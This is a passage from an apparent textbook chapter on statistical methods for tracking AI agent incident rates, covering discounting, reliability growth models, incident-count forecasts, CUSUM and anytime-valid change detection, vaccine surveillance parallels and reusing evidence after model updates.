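With a three-month window, an incident from last quarter counts fully one day and not at all the next. Discounting avoids this by gradually reducing the weight of old data. It needs only a small change to the gamma prior from earlier, in which a is the number of incidents seen so far and b the exposure. Before adding each month's data, the analyst multiplies both by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1:

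new a = δ × old a + this month's incidents

new b = δ × old b + this month's exposure

Multiplying both a and b by δ leaves the average rate, a / b, unchanged but makes the distribution wider. The added uncertainty is appropriate if the rate may have moved in an unknown direction.

The sceptical analyst from the earlier example started with 40 incidents in 4 million tasks. Suppose the updated agent performs a million tasks a month and has 4, 6, 3 and 5 incidents in its first four months. With δ = 0.8, the first month gives a = 0.8 × 40 + 4 = 36 and b = 0.8 × 4 + 1 = 4.2, for a rate of 8.6 incidents per million tasks.

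| Month after the update | Incidents | No discount | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| 95% range after month 4 | | 5.5 to 9.2 | 4.4 to 9.0 | 2.6 to 8.7 |

The four months since the update averaged 4.5 incidents per million. Without a discount, data from the old version still dominate the estimate, and its 95% range excludes 4.5. With δ = 0.5, the estimate is close to the recent average, but the range is very wide. In the long run, the estimate uses the equivalent of 1 / (1 − δ) months of data, which is five months when δ is 0.8 and two when it is 0.5.

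The analyst can use past counts to help choose δ. Each month's posterior implies a probability for every possible count in the next month, so the analyst can compare values of δ by multiplying the probabilities of the observed counts under each value. The four counts in the table are about four times as probable with δ = 0.5 as with no discount. This is mild evidence for reducing the weight of older months quickly, but four months are too few to settle the choice.

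### Quality as a random walk

Discounting is a rule of thumb, but a model of how quality moves leads to nearly the same calculation. Zhang and Esposito treat an agent's reliability, θ, as a random walk. Apart from the changes engineers make on purpose, each week adds a random step with an average of zero and a variance of q. The steps are independent, so their variances add. If a review leaves the company with an estimate of θ whose variance is P, then s weeks later the variance is

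P + qs

A review of n sessions has a variance of its own, σ² / n, where σ² is the variance of the scores from one session to the next. Combining the old estimate with the new review brings the variance down to

1 / (1 / (P + qs) + n / σ²)

Suppose the variance P is 0.01, which means a typical error of 0.1 on the quality scale, and q is 0.005 a week. After six weeks without a review, P is 0.04 and the typical error has doubled to 0.2. A review with a variance of 0.0133 brings P back to 1 / (25 + 75) = 0.01.

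The same reasoning works for an incident rate if the logarithm of the rate follows the random walk, so that a step of 0.1 is a change of about 10%. If 4 incidents are expected in a month, that month's count can be used to estimate the logarithm with a variance of about 1/4. With δ = 0.8, the latest month eventually gets a fifth of the total weight, so the variance after each update settles at about 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. This requires a variance of 0.0625 just before each new count arrives (1 / 0.0625 + 1 / 0.25 = 1 / 0.05), so drift must add 0.0125 every month. The square root of 0.0125 is about 0.11, so a discount of 0.8 suits a rate that typically moves by about 11% a month. For δ = 0.5, the figure is about 35%.

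Drift also limits how accurately the company can ever estimate the rate. At 4 incidents a month and 11% drift, the typical error of the estimate is about 22% even right after a new count, whether the record covers two years or twenty. Only more incidents per month, or a different kind of evidence, would reduce this error.

### How often to review

If evidence goes out of date at a known speed, the company can work out how often to renew it. Let c be the cost of a review, h the number of weeks between reviews, and κ the weekly loss per unit of variance in the estimate, which comes from decisions based on a wrong picture of the agent. If each review is accurate enough that its own error hardly matters, the variance climbs from about 0 to qh between reviews and averages qh / 2. The weekly cost is then

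c / h + κqh / 2

The first term falls as reviews become rarer and the second rises. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the review-interval rule:

**h = √(2c / (κq))**

With a review cost of $2,000, a κ of $200,000 and a q of 0.005, the best interval is √(4,000 / 1,000), or two weeks. If the variance of the agent's drift were four times as large, the best interval would be one week.

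Zhang and Esposito's conditions for this rule are that the loss from a wrong estimate grows with the square of the error, and that engineers can respond in proportion to what a review finds without running out of capacity. If engineers can't act on the findings, or their repair schedule is already fixed, a review has no value because it changes nothing. When findings pile up waiting for engineers, more repair capacity would probably help more than extra reviews.

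The sampling error of a review must also be small compared with the drift between reviews. It isn't in the earlier example, where the review variance is 0.0133 and two weeks of drift add only 0.01. In that case, Zhang and Esposito's full cost formula gives a review interval of about 1.6 weeks.

Knowing q is the hardest condition to meet, as the wide interval around Zara's five-week horizon showed. A random walk with small steps also poorly describes an agent that stays the same for two months and then changes overnight. Moderate errors do little harm, however. Overestimating q by a factor of four halves the time between reviews, and reviewing twice as often as necessary raises the total cost by only 25%.

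### Models in which failures fall as faults are repaired

A random walk is equally likely to rise or fall, but developers fix faults, so they may expect the rate to fall. Software engineers have built this expectation into *reliability growth models* since the 1970s.

The Jelinski–Moranda model is one of the simplest. A program starts with N faults, each of which adds the same amount, φ, to the failure rate. Every failure reveals one fault, and programmers remove it perfectly. After i repairs, the rate is

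φ × (N − i)

If the company's agent started with 20 faults that each caused 0.5 incidents per million tasks, its incident rate was 10 per million. Repairing 12 of the faults would lower the rate to 4 per million.

The Goel–Okumoto model treats the number of faults as random, with an average of a. Each fault has a probability of 1 − e^(−bt) of having caused a failure by the time the program has done an amount of work t. By the thinning result from earlier, the number of failures up to t is a Poisson count with mean

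a × (1 − e^(−bt))

and the rate at t is abe^(−bt). With a = 50 and b = 0.2 per million tasks, the rate starts at 10 per million and reaches 4 after about 4.6 million tasks. By then the company should have found 30 faults, with 20 still to come.

Both models assume that all faults are equally likely to cause failures, so they ignore the diminishing returns from repairs that Littlewood and Strigini found. Other models account for them and are less optimistic.

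Zhao and colleagues fitted eight reliability growth models to 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's road tests in California. The models require as input the distance between consecutive disengagements, but Waymo reported monthly totals. The team therefore placed each month's disengagements at random along that month's miles, and repeated this to check whether the placement affected the results. After every disengagement, they used each model to predict the distance to the next one.

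The models disagreed widely, so the team compared their predictions with what happened next. If a model's predictions are sound, the actual distance should be shorter than its predicted median half the time, shorter than its predicted lower quartile a quarter of the time, and so on. By this standard, most of the models were consistently biased. Goel–Okumoto was too optimistic, some others were too pessimistic, and Musa–Okumoto did best.

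Zhao and colleagues then recalibrated the models. For example, if the next disengagement had come sooner than a model's predicted median 70% of the time, recalibration would shift that model's later predictions towards shorter times. This removed most of the bias and brought the forecasts of four models into rough agreement. After the 400th disengagement, all four predicted better than the recalibrated Goel–Okumoto model.

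The best estimate at the end of the data was a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. If distances follow the exponential distribution of a Poisson process, the mean is roughly 11,000 miles, or about 90 disengagements per million miles. This estimate is good enough for planning road tests, but it is weak evidence about safety, given what disengagements measure.

Zhao and colleagues point out that a good forecasting record doesn't protect against a bad update. The most important prediction is for the period after the latest change, and that change may have broken the trend. In the Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto models, the rate can only fall. Suppose the company's agent has 8 equal-sized faults left, which together cause 4 incidents per million tasks, and an update adds 10 more faults of the same size. The rate jumps to 9 per million, while the model still predicts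 4. The average wait for the next incident drops from 250,000 tasks to about 111,000, but even at the old rate there was a 36% chance of an incident within 111,000 tasks. The company would therefore need several more incidents to tell that the trend had broken.

The assumption that each failure leads to one permanent repair fits updates to AI models even less well. A programmer who corrects one line of code can often list what else the change affects, while retraining a model to stop one kind of error may change its behaviour on many unrelated tasks, and there may be no separate fault to count or remove. A growth model can still describe the general trend across many updates, but the assumption no longer explains why the trend should continue.

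### A forecast of recorded incidents

In November 2025, a team of forecasters fitted a Poisson regression to the AI Incident Database's yearly totals to predict counts years ahead. In its basic form, this method assumes that each year's count follows a Poisson distribution and that the logarithm of the mean follows a straight line, so the mean grows by a constant percentage each year. The team let the slope of this line change in 2021, when the counts began to climb faster, and gave recent years extra weight.

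They tested the model by hiding each year from 2022 to 2024 and forecasting it from the years before:

| Year | Forecast | Count in the team's data | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | −7% |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | −19% |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | −5% |

The regression's forecasts missed by 16 incidents on average, and all three were too low. A simpler method, which scaled up the average of the last three years by recent growth, missed by 26 on average. But the simpler method was closer in 2022 and 2023, so the regression's lower average error comes entirely from 2024.

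The test was easier than a real forecast in two ways. The team put the bend at 2021 because they could see it in the data, which a forecaster at the end of 2021 could hardly have done. They also adjusted the width of their 90% prediction intervals until all three years fell inside, so the intervals have not been independently tested.

The median forecast was 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030, or growth of about 45% a year. The 90% interval for 2030 was roughly 1,250 to 2,500. The team's summary of a 6- to 11-fold increase by 2030 compares this interval with the 2024 count of 215. Relative to their median forecast for 2025, the increase is about 4- to 8-fold.

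### How the forecast has done so far

The 2025 figure was only partly a forecast, because the model used the incidents already recorded that year. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that the year's incidents had passed the 2024 total by October.

Even so, 302 was too low. Stanford HAI's 2026 report gives 362 incidents for 2025, which is 20% more. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, since a Poisson count with a mean of 302 has a standard deviation of about 17.

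Part of the gap comes from different incident counts for 2024. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 233, while the forecasters had 215. They had merged the database with a separate classification of risks and probably lost the unclassified incidents, since their seven risk categories add up to exactly 215. Scaling their forecast up by 233 / 215 gives 327. Stanford HAI's total is 11% higher than this, compared with 20% higher than the original forecast.

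The total has kept growing since then. The database's staff publish lists of new entries with the date of each incident. In Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, and two later lists, the dates show how many entries concern earlier years:

| Added to the database | New entries | Dated 2024 | Dated 2025 | Dated 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 7 | 82 | 13 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 10 | 33 | 62 |
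| May to July 2026 | 148 | 4 | 41 | 91 |

Stanford HAI's 2026 report counts 362 incidents for 2025. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) dates that report to 13 April, so its count can't include the 41 incidents from 2025 that editors added from May onwards. Unless editors also removed some, the 2025 total had reached at least 403 by the end of July. It could be as high as 436 if the report included none of the 33 incidents added between February and April. Even the scaled-up forecast of 327 is 19% to 25% below these totals.

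The three lists also add 21 incidents to the 2024 total, raising it from 233 to at least 254. The backtest's small error for 2024 was therefore partly due to when the team happened to download the data. A forecast of a database count needs to specify the date of the count, because later additions change the total.

The forecast for 2026 is 438 incidents, and by the end of July the database had 166 from that year. Scaling that count from seven months to twelve gives about 285, but this leaves out incidents entered late, so it is too early to say whether the forecast is too high.

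### Why forecasting counts is not forecasting risk

The model forecasts each year's total using only past counts by date, so it forecasts the product of reporting probability, exposure and incident rate, not each factor separately. Even an exactly right forecast for 2030 therefore won't show how dangerous AI systems have become.

The forecast implies a 6.3-fold increase in recorded incidents between 2025 and 2030. If AI use grows tenfold and reporting stays the same, incidents per use will fall by 37%. If use only triples, incidents per use will roughly double. If use triples and editors also record twice the share of incidents, incidents per use will hardly change.

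The direction of the forecast is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the team built growth into the model. They adjusted the fitted totals to prevent dips they considered implausible, so the model could not easily have predicted a fall. They acknowledge that they forecast recorded incidents rather than all harm, and that one person compiled half of the reports.

Forecasts for particular kinds of incident depend even more on the editors' choices. Atherton explains that the latest list contains a cluster of cases from Kosovo because reports of manipulated election media prompted a search of older local coverage. A forecast extrapolated from this cluster would reflect research effort as well as the number of political deepfakes. The forecasters recommend that policy prioritise the fastest-growing categories, but the growth in those categories could reflect where editors have been looking.

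A different measure can reverse the trend. The OECD says that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. News coverage is a poor measure of exposure, so this doesn't show that AI is getting safer. But a forecaster who extrapolated this share would predict a decline for the same years in which the database forecast shows steep growth.

Count forecasts are still useful for planning workloads. A regulator that has to read every report, or a database team that has to edit them, needs to know how many will arrive, whatever the cause.

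A company that knows its own exposure can forecast use and the incident rate separately. With a discount of 0.8, the company in the running example estimated 6.5 incidents per million tasks after four months. If it expects 2 million tasks next month, it should plan for about 13 incidents, with a standard deviation of about 4. In that case, a jump from 5 incidents to 13 would not indicate that the agent had become worse.

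## Detecting that the rate has changed

Suppose the company's agent runs a million tasks a month and has settled at 5 incidents a month. The company wants to know as soon as possible if the rate goes up, so an analyst checks the log every week. The analyst needs a rule for when to raise an alarm, and the ordinary intervals from earlier don't provide one.

### Why weekly checks produce false alarms

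A 95% interval allows a 5% chance of error each time someone uses it. If each week's count has an independent 5% chance of falling outside its interval, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95^52 = 0.93

even if the agent never changes. (With about one incident a week, Garwood's intervals are wrong less than 5% of the time, but the errors still add up.)

Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm less when each test uses the running total instead of that week's count, because successive totals share most of their incidents. But the chance still grows with each test. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) shows how quickly it grows when researchers keep testing accumulating data at the 5% level, and how strict each test has to be to keep the overall chance at 5%.

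| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm with 5% tests | Level each test needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

After 50 looks at the data, the chance of a false alarm is 32%, and with unlimited looks a false alarm is certain. Pocock's correction works only if the researchers decide in advance how many times they will look. That requirement suits a clinical trial, but the company wants to keep watching for as long as the agent is in use.

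### The Poisson CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for open-ended monitoring in 1954. It is called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, describe the version for Poisson counts:

1. Choose the normal rate λ₀ and a higher rate λ₁ that would be worth detecting. Here these are 5 and 10 incidents a month.
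2. Calculate the reference value k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / (ln λ₁ − ln λ₀), which is 5 / 0.693, or about 7.2.
3. Each month, add the count minus k to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold h.

The reference value is the count that is equally probable at both rates. A count of n is 2^n × e^(−5) times as probable at a rate of 10 as at a rate of 5. This ratio equals 1 when n is about 7.2, so a count of 8 or more is evidence that the rate has risen to 10, and a count of 7 or fewer is evidence that it has not.

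In this invented series, the rate doubles after month 6 and the threshold is 5:

| Month | Incidents | Incidents minus 7.2 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −3.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3 | −4.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | −3.2 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 10 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.8 | 7.4 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the third month after the change. No single month would have been convincing, since a count of 10 or more occurs in 3% of months at the old rate. The chart also gives a rough date for the change, because the sum was last at zero in month 6.

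A lower threshold detects a change sooner but raises more false alarms. With a threshold of 5, the average time to a false alarm is about 187 months, and the average time to detect a doubling is 2.6 months. With a threshold of 3, these fall to about 50 months and 2.0 months. False alarms become almost four times as frequent, and the company detects a doubling less than three weeks sooner. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given average time to a false alarm.

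These averages assume that incidents are independent (a single cluster of related incidents can set off the alarm) and that the company knows its normal rate. In practice, it has to estimate that rate from past counts. Heidema and colleagues set charts to run for at least 150 periods, on average, before a false alarm. When they estimated the normal rate from past data and treated the estimate as exact, the true average fell short of 150 in 40% to 60% of cases.

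One remedy is to set the threshold as if the normal rate were at its upper confidence limit, calculated by Garwood's method. After four months with 20 incidents, the 95% upper limit is 7.3 a month, which is higher than the reference value, so the threshold would have to be very high. After a year with 60 incidents, the limit is 6.2 a month, and the chart becomes more practical.

Heidema and colleagues tested the remedy on records of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, among travellers returning from 86 countries. The corrected chart raised ten alarms, nine of which matched outbreaks in the published literature. The uncorrected chart raised 26, of which 14 matched. The correction removed 11 of the 12 false alarms but also made the chart miss five real outbreaks.

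### Tests that allow any number of looks

A CUSUM chart will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Other monitors, such as those defined in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026), keep the probability of ever raising one at or below a chosen α.

The simplest of these tests compares two rates through their likelihood ratio, which shows how much more probable the data are at one rate than at the other. For N incidents in t months, the ratio for 10 against 5 is

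2^N × e^(−5t)

The ratio starts at 1. If the rate is still 5, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which may rise or fall but always has an expected value of 1. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the company raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20, it can therefore check the log every minute for ten years with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

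Keeping the guarantee makes detection slower after a quiet period. In the invented series, six normal months shrink the ratio to 0.0001. The three bad months raise it only to 0.016, and reaching 20 would take about four more months at the new rate. The CUSUM reacts sooner because it discards the evidence from quiet periods when it resets to zero. But the reset also breaks the guarantee, as *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, so anyone who uses the CUSUM has to measure its false-alarm rate separately.

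If the company had instead started the test at the beginning of month 7, for example because it released an update that day, the ratio would have been 3.4 after one month and 24 after two. Starting a new test with each update is therefore sensible, though the 5% then applies to each update separately.

The company must also choose what size of increase to test for. If the true rate rises from 5 to 6, a test of 10 against 5 will tend to favour 5, while a test of 6 against 5 will slowly detect the increase. Davis (2013) reports in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that two such tests of the same vaccine gave opposite answers because they looked for increases of different sizes.

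Martin Kulldorff's MaxSPRT test uses whichever higher rate best fits the data so far. The analyst must set a maximum length of surveillance in advance. In *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024), Lindon and Kallus instead average the likelihood ratio over many possible rates. Their test needs no end date, and the normal rate may vary over time as long as the analyst knows how it varies.

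### How long detection takes when incidents are rare

Lindon and Kallus also work out how quickly the evidence builds up. If the rate changes from λ₀ to λ₁, the logarithm of the ratio eventually grows each month by an average of

λ₁ ln(λ₁ / λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

An alarm at the 5% level needs a logarithm of ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by the monthly growth gives the approximate time to an alarm for a test that starts when the rate changes:

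| Change in incidents per month | Growth per month | Months to alarm | Incidents by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 1.93 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.193 | 15.5 | 16 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.0193 | 155 | 16 |
| 0.5 to 5 | 7.01 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 5 to 2.5 | 0.77 | 3.9 | 10 |

A company that checks monthly will need about two months to detect a doubling from 5 to 10 incidents a month, and about sixteen months to detect one from 0.5 to 1. Both take about 16 incidents, because the number needed to detect a doubling is the same at any starting rate. This is a grim result for serious harms, since about eight of those 16 incidents would not have happened at the old rate. Even if the company accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, it would need about eight months to detect the doubling from 0.5 to 1. Large jumps are much easier to detect, and a tenfold increase is typically detectable after two incidents.

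### Finding the date afterwards

An online alarm can use only the data available so far. Retrospective change-point methods use a completed record to estimate when the rate changed, so they can also draw on later data.

To locate a single change, the analyst tries every possible date, estimates one rate before it and another after it, and picks the date that makes the counts most probable. In the nine-month series, that date is the end of month 6. A rate of 5 before it and 9.7 after it makes the counts 23 times as probable as a constant rate of 6.6.

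Two rates always fit the data at least as well as one, so these methods add a penalty for each change. Raaj's team used one of them, PELT, to find the jump in the deepfake record. PELT gives a specific date for each change, while the hidden-state model the team used for self-driving cars gives the probability that each month belongs to each state. With both methods, the number of changes depends partly on settings the analyst chooses.

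Retrospective methods are most useful for investigation, such as checking whether a rise began before or after an update. But if an analyst searches the record for the most suspicious date and then runs the coin-toss test on the counts before and after it, the p-value will be too low, because the search already compared many dates.

### Weekly surveillance of vaccines

Vaccine safety researchers have the longest experience of using such tests to monitor a product in wide use. In the late 1990s, over 500,000 American infants received Rotashield, a vaccine against rotavirus, before its maker withdrew it because it could cause a dangerous bowel obstruction. This and other cases led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health insurers to build a faster system. Since 2005 they have counted vaccinations and certain medical problems among millions of patients, usually every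 week, and applied sequential tests to the counts.

In an early success that Davis describes, the system detected an increase in seizures 7 to 10 days after children received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Their risk was about twice that of children who received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection (95% interval 1.4 to 2.7 times). After further analyses confirmed the result, the government began recommending separate injections for the first dose in young children.

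AI companies should note an error from a trial run on insurers' old records. The trial run suggested that a new whooping-cough vaccine caused more seizures than the one it replaced, although earlier studies had found the opposite. The insurers had probably become better at recording seizures, so children who received the newer vaccine had more of them on file. Once Davis and colleagues adjusted for this trend in recording, the new vaccine had the lower risk.

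Some alarms also fade. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review of 18 studies, cites a fivefold increase in a nerve disorder that appeared soon after the launch of Shingrix, a shingles vaccine, but did not last. In January 2023 the system raised a possible link between a COVID-19 booster and strokes in older people. According to *Ischemic stroke after COVID-19 bivalent vaccine administration*, American and European regulators found no increased risk in their own databases. The agencies treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, and the system works largely because they have other databases to check.

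Late records are another difficulty because, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* explains, most sequential tests assume that the data used in earlier analyses won't change. Some vaccine studies wait 12 weeks for late records to arrive. An AI company whose customers report losses months after they occur must also choose between waiting for a more complete count and testing sooner.

### What companies and researchers have tried on AI models

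A change can be hard to recognise from complaints. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic, says that users began reporting worse answers from Claude models in early August 2025. Anthropic at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and only in late August did it open the investigation that found three infrastructure bugs. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

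Claude Code had a similar problem the next spring, which LeadDev traces to three changes. One on 4 March 2026 lowered the default amount of reasoning, one on 26 March introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and one on 16 April instructed the model to write less. Because each change affected different users at different times, the overall effect looked like a vague decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. It reversed the last change on 20 April.

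A CUSUM on complaints per session might have distinguished a real change from random variation sooner, since complaints are far more common than serious incidents. But it would not have identified the causes, because three overlapping changes can look like a single gradual one in the total. To find them, the company would also have needed separate counts for each version and setting.

Outsiders can test whether a model has changed without waiting for complaints. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 commercial model services for more than four months. Some services return the answer along with the probabilities the model gave to several possible next words or word fragments. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the team compared averages from different times and tested whether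 the difference was larger than random reshuffling of the requests would produce. The method can detect a single step of extra training, and hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at one OpenAI model's prices. The team found 37 suspected unannounced changes.

The test doesn't show whether a change made the model better or worse, and new hardware can also trigger it. Only 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace returned the probabilities the test needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a test that needs only the model's answers.

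*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) uses an anytime-valid test to monitor how often a document-retrieval system misses what it should find, and keeps the same test running when the operator replaces the model. In simulations with a 5% limit on false alarms, the test raised a false alarm after a model replacement in at most 2.5% of runs, and it detected real deterioration in more than 92%.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) monitors a single task and raises an alarm if the agent seems to be failing. *CURA* (2026) tried an anytime-valid alarm on agents that operate computers. The false alarm rate was 9.7%, within the limit of 10%, but the alarm caught fewer failures early than the paper's main method. Such alarms are safeguards that can prevent incidents. They don't track the incident rate, and adding one changes the rate a company is trying to monitor.

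### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm on the incident log means the expected number of recorded incidents has probably risen. The cause, by the observation equation, could be a change in reporting, exposure, quality or the task mix.

Exposure is the easiest cause to deal with if the company knows it. The company can scale the CUSUM's reference value to the number of tasks each month, using 7.2 for a million tasks and 14.4 for two million. Four other checks help separate the remaining causes.

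The company runs a fixed set of test tasks every week and records how many fail. Customers' habits can't affect the result, so a higher failure rate suggests that the system has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends such tests for companies that rent their models, since suppliers may change them without notice. If 10% of 400 tasks normally fail, a rise to 15% is about twice the typical chance error between two runs. But no practical test set is large enough to measure a rate of 5 incidents per million tasks, so the company has to use more common failures as a proxy. Both of Anthropic's episodes show that a normal test result is weak evidence that nothing has changed when the tests don't resemble real use.

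Incident reports can be compared with an unrelated series of complaints. If reports of lost data and billing complaints both double, customers have probably become more numerous or quicker to complain. Zhang and Esposito used technical tickets this way for their interviewing agent. The comparison fails if publicity, such as a news story about agents that delete files, affects only one kind of complaint.

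In a constant-effort audit, reviewers check the same number of randomly chosen tasks each month by the same procedure. A change in customers' willingness to report incidents can't affect what the reviewers find. But incidents are so rare that even audits concentrated on risky tasks are slow to confirm a change in the rate.

**Staggered releases.** In the earlier test for faulty releases, only a random half of customers get the update at first. Both halves see the same news and bring similar work, so a difference between them points to the update. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix first tries new software on a small group, using a sequential test that can stop the release automatically. Lindon and Kallus describe a new version at a large streaming company that crashed during playback. Customer-support calls from its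 users rose sharply, and the test detected the difference almost immediately.

Staggered releases work far less well for rare incidents. Suppose an update doubles the agent's incident rate from 5 to 10 per million tasks. With half the customers on each version, the company expects 2.5 incidents a month from the old version and 5 from the new one. Lindon and Kallus's formula for two groups gives about seven months until an alarm, compared with 1.6 months when the whole service changes and the company knows the old rate exactly. If the company instead counts an event 100 times as common, the alarm takes about two days.

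The checks are most informative in combination, because each cause should leave a different pattern:

| Cause of the rise | Fixed test tasks | Unrelated complaints | Incidents per audited task | Old and new versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The update made the agent worse | Worse | Steady | Up | New one worse |
| A supplier changed a shared component | Worse | Steady | Up | No difference |
| Customers brought harder work | Steady | Steady | Up | No difference |
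| The agent did more tasks | Steady | Up | Steady | No difference |
| Customers reported more | Steady | Up | Steady | No difference |

The last two rows look the same, but the company can tell them apart by counting tasks. Real cases will be less clear, because two causes can act at once and each check has random error.

### When the baseline follows the drift

All these alarms compare the present with a baseline, which many systems keep updating. *FluBreaks*, which looks for flu epidemics in Google search data, takes its baseline from a moving window of seven recent weeks and leaves a one-week gap between that window and the current week. This lets it adjust for slow seasonal changes and still detect a sudden outbreak.

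A moving baseline can hide gradual deterioration. Suppose the agent's incident rate rises by 5% a month, and the company compares each month with the average of the previous three. The expected count will always be about 10% above the baseline, while the CUSUM's reference value is 44% above it. The running sum will keep returning to zero, even though the rate will more than triple in two years. With a fixed baseline of 5, the rate would pass the reference value in the eighth month, and an alarm would follow.

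The problem is worse if failures enter the baseline. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a monitor that predicts when a robot is about to fail and adjusts its alarm threshold as it runs. The monitor flagged only 29% of failures when it updated the threshold after every attempt, compared with 94% when it updated the threshold only after successful attempts.

The company can run two charts, one with a moving baseline to detect sudden jumps and one with a fixed baseline to detect drift. Resetting the fixed baseline is sometimes reasonable, for example after a major update, but with frequent resets this chart can miss drift too. Seven updates that each raise the rate by 10% will nearly double it, and a chart that is reset after each update may never raise an alarm. A third chart should therefore compare the rate with the highest one the company is willing to accept, and that limit should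 stay the same when the agent changes.

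## Reusing the record after a model update or a move to new conditions

A company can restart its alarm chart after an update, but if it also discards its old counts, it loses most of what it knows about its agent. Suppose the company replaces the agent every three months. At a million tasks a month and 4 incidents per million tasks, each version has about 12 incidents before it is replaced. Garwood's interval for the incident rate then runs from 2.1 to 7.0 per million, and the company reaches that precision only on the day it retires the version. If one incident in ten is serious, 30% of versions will have no serious incidents.

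Pooling incidents from every version narrows the interval but can hide a change in the newest version. Eight versions over two years would have 96 incidents between them, for an interval of 3.2 to 4.9 per million. That interval describes the average of all eight versions, seven of which no longer run. If the newest had double the rate of the others, the two-year average would rise only from 4 to 4.5 per million.

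A self-driving fleet that moves to a new city has the same problem. Safety assessors often either reuse all of the old evidence or throw it all away, according to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026). Several methods let them count part of the old evidence.

### Giving old incidents a partial weight

Medical statisticians often want to add patients from an earlier trial to a new one. The *power prior* lets them do so at a discount, by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power w between 0 and 1. For n₀ incidents in exposure E₀, the Poisson likelihood is proportional to λ^(n₀) e^(−E₀λ). Raised to the power w, it becomes

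λ^(wn₀) e^(−wE₀λ)

which is the likelihood of wn₀ incidents in exposure wE₀. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* gives the same reading for trials, where the method in effect adds w × n₀ patients to the current study. If the new version has n incidents in exposure E, the estimated rate is

(wn₀ + n) / (wE₀ + E)

Here a single weight applies to the old version's whole record, whereas the discounting described earlier for a continuing series lowers each month's weight as it ages.

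Suppose the company's old version had 40 incidents in 4 million tasks, and the new one has had 4 in its first million:

| Weight | Old incidents counted | Old tasks counted | Estimated rate per million | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.1 to 8.8 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 1.2 million | 7.3 | 4.2 to 11.2 |
| 1 | 40 | 4 million | 8.8 | 6.4 to 11.6 |

An analyst who gives the old record full weight is in the same position as the sceptic in the earlier example. Even at a weight of 0.3, three quarters of the counted incidents come from the old version, and the range excludes the new version's own rate of 4. A longer old record would need a smaller weight to have the same influence. If there are several past versions, the company can give each its own weight. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes a method of this kind for clinical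 trials.

### How much weight is right?

The best weight depends on how different the versions are. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the weight that best predicts the new data. For a single Poisson rate it becomes

w = 1 / (1 + 2E₀D), with D = λ₀ ln(λ₀ / λ) − λ₀ + λ

where λ₀ is the old rate and λ the new one. D measures how far apart the two rates are, and is zero if they are equal. The table applies this to the company's 4 million old tasks, at 10 incidents per million:

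| True new rate per million | Best weight | What the old tasks are worth | The most any old record could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 million new tasks | No limit |
| 8 | 0.35 | 1.4 million | 2.2 million |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.41 million | 0.45 million |
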